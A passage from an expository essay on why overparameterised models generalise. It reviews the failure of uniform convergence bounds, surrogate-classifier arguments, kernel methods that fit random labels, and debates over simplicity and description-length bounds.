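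They began with an experiment. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, adjusting the weights after every single image, and varied the number of training examples *m*. Test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.43}$, while the margin bounds grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. With 16 times as much data, test error would therefore fall by about 70% and the bounds would grow more than sixfold. The cause is that the weights move further from their starting point as the data set grows. (With larger batches, the bounds behaved better.)

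They then constructed a linear classifier for which uniform convergence provably fails. Each input has a few signal coordinates that determine the label and a very large number that contain only noise. One gradient step from zero aligns the signal weights correctly. It also adds each training example's noise, multiplied by its label, to the noise weights. The table shows approximate scores for examples with the label +1 when there are 1,000 noise coordinates per training example.

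| Example | Score from signal | Score from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The classifier labels the training examples correctly. It also labels new examples correctly, because their noise is unrelated to the noise it stored from training. But if we reverse the noise in the training examples, it misclassifies every one of them. Because the noise is symmetrical, the reversed data set was exactly as likely to arise as the original.

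Uniform convergence lets us exclude a small share of improbable data sets, but the reversed data sets are as common as the originals, so we can't exclude them all. On a reversed data set, the classifier's error is 100%, although its true error is close to zero. A bound that covers every classifier on every remaining data set must therefore allow a difference of nearly 100 percentage points between the two errors, even when every classifier in the class has very low true error.

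Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network trained to separate points on two spheres, one slightly larger than the other. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points. Its decision boundary was accurate overall but bent around each training point.

Uniform convergence is known to be necessary for learnability in classification, but *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) argues that it can still fail to explain how one algorithm generalises on one distribution, which is the question about deep networks. A better objection to Nagarajan and Kolter's result is that the failure is harmless, because the misleading data sets make a good classifier look bad, and a guarantee only needs to rule out bad classifiers that look good. They accept that a purely one-sided bound would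 escape their argument, but they point out that existing techniques are two-sided, and they extend the result to PAC-Bayes bounds. They leave open whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularisation.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, agree that uniform convergence fails for the trained classifier in such examples but show that it can still contribute to a proof. They introduce a surrogate classifier that resembles the trained one but depends less on the details of the data. They use uniform convergence to bound the surrogate's generalisation gap, and separate arguments to bound the difference between the two classifiers.

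In one of their examples, the inputs are strings of bits, and the classifier is wrong only on the exact opposites of its training inputs. With 40 bits and 1,000 training examples, its true error is below one in a billion, yet it misclassifies every example in a data set of those opposites. The surrogate discards some of the bits of each training input and averages over their possible values. If it discards 20 of the 40 bits, the theorem limits the original classifier's expected error to about 0.7%.

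Their other example is linear regression with more predictors than data points, where the surrogate is the fit to the same data with the noise in the targets removed. In both examples, Negrea and colleagues know exactly how the data were generated and therefore what to leave out of the surrogate. For a network trained on photographs, most of the difficulty is in finding a suitable surrogate.

### Exact fits without neural networks

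The 2016 experiments already showed that none of these difficulties is unique to deep networks. Zhang and colleagues also fitted linear models with at least as many coefficients as examples. Infinitely many settings then fit the training data exactly, and gradient descent from zero determines which one training reaches. With one example that has inputs 1 and 2 and target 5, the weights (5, 0) and (1, 2) both fit. Each step moves the weights in the direction of the input, so training ends at (1, 2), which is also the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

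In general, the solution is a weighted sum of the training inputs, and one can find the weights α by solving

$$K\alpha = y,$$

where *y* lists the targets and each entry of the table *K* measures the similarity of two training inputs. Methods that work from such similarities are called kernel methods. If *K* is invertible, the equation has a solution for any targets, so the method also fits random labels perfectly.

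For MNIST, the kernel matrix takes up 30 gigabytes, and Zhang and colleagues solved the linear system in under three minutes on a workstation. The solution fits every training label and misclassifies 1.2% of test digits, or 0.6% if the images first go through a fixed wavelet filter. Regularisation improved neither figure. On CIFAR-10, a kernel method applied to the raw pixels had a test error of 46%. Preprocessing the images with a convolutional network with random filters reduced this to 17%, and adding regularisation reduced it to 15%.

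A preference for small weights doesn't fully explain why models generalise, because Zhang and colleagues found that the norm of a solution doesn't predict how well it generalises. On MNIST, applying a wavelet filter to the images increased the norm from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error.

In 2018, Belkin and colleagues found that the norms in the usual kernel bounds grow with the size of the data set when the labels are noisy. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain a related objection to classical bounds. If even the best possible classifier is wrong on a share *q* of new examples because of noise, then a model with no training errors has a gap of at least *q* between its training error and its error on new examples, however much data it has. They call the resulting bounds vacuous, which is too strong, because a guarantee that the gap is at most 10 percentage points would be very useful.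 But the gap can't shrink towards zero as the classical bounds do, so those bounds can't apply to the method.

Wilson uses simple models to argue that the generalisation of deep networks was never mysterious. One is a degree-150 polynomial with a larger penalty on higher powers. The penalty leads it to choose a simple curve when the data follow one, but it can still fit pure noise exactly. Wilson calls this preference a soft inductive bias, since it favours some solutions without excluding any. A Gaussian process, which is closely related to kernel methods, reproduces the results of the 2016 experiment with partly corrupted CIFAR-10 labels. It makes no training errors at any level of corruption, and its accuracy on new images declines steadily as corruption increases.

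The examples show that models that statisticians understand can fit noise perfectly and still generalise well, but they don't show that deep networks generalise for the same reason. A person wrote down the penalty that favours some polynomials over others, whereas a network's preference for some solutions has to come from its architecture, weights or training, and researchers disagree about where. Zhang and colleagues looked to gradient descent. Wilson thinks gradient descent plays only a minor part, and cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they fit the training data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. On this view, solutions that generalise well take up far more of the space of possible weights than solutions that generalise poorly.

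### Simplicity without a theorem

Wilson's explanation, like many others, appeals to the simplicity of individual solutions. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this is a different kind of simplicity from the one in the classical theory. In that theory, a model class is simple if it has low capacity, whether or not the individual rules in it are simple, and a theorem connects low capacity to a small generalisation gap whatever the labels are. The newer accounts start from a class that can fit anything and add a preference for solutions with small weights, smooth curves or short descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for these properties. They argue that calling them "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like an application of Occam's razor.

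The simplicity of a single rule depends on the language used to describe it, and this matters in practice. If a guarantee of 16.6% allows only 4,000 bits, it would no longer hold under a code that needs a few thousand more bits to describe the same network.

The bound for short descriptions seems to be the missing theorem, since it applies to the particular network that training found and holds for any code fixed in advance. Sterkenburg and colleagues correctly reply that it is useful only if the networks that fit the data are compressible in that code, which is an assumption about the problem. The classical theory also needs an assumption about the problem to guarantee a low true error, because a small class guarantees a small gap between training error and true error, but not that any rule in the class fits the data.

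The theories differ in what they predict before training. With a small class, we know in advance that the training error will be close to the true error. With a large network, we have to train it and measure the length of its description before we know whether the gap is small, and for random labels it won't be. The description bound can show that a trained network has generalised, but it doesn't explain why training on photographs produces networks with short descriptions.

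Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to supply the missing explanation of generalisation. One is to assume that the world is simple, but this is a large metaphysical claim, and others have argued that a preference for simplicity isn't useful for every task. Another is to point to how people collect and organise data. A third is to look for regularities in one domain at a time. For example, Batterman and Woodward argue that photographs have distinctive statistical patterns that deep networks are well suited to find. Domain-specific explanations like this are the most promising because researchers can test them by changing the data, though they lack the generality of the classical theory.

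### Which conclusions survive

No objection refutes the argument against label-blind measures. No later work has made the VC dimension, the Rademacher complexity of the full class or uniform stability informative for a network that fits random labels, and none could, because the large gap on random labels is a counterexample to any smaller label-blind bound. Than and Phan's theorem shows that new bounds are still worth checking against that counterexample.

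Zhang and colleagues went too far when they presented this as a failure of traditional approaches in general, because PAC-Bayes bounds date from the late 1990s and take the labels into account. They also wrote in 2016 that researchers had yet to find a precise formal measure under which these enormous networks are simple. Description length is such a measure, and it has since given useful guarantees for networks of that size. Wilson complains, with some justice, that the 2021 retrospective covers this whole approach in a single sentence.

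Wilson goes too far in the other direction by claiming that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation. The mathematics existed in 2016, but nobody had used it to obtain a non-vacuous bound for a network with more parameters than examples. Wilson also acknowledges that why larger networks tend to find more compressible solutions is still an open question.

Nagarajan and Kolter say in their title only that uniform convergence "may be" unable to explain generalisation, and their evidence supports no stronger claim. They proved that it fails for particular constructed problems, and they conjecture that networks trained on real data have the same kind of fine irregularities in their decision boundaries.
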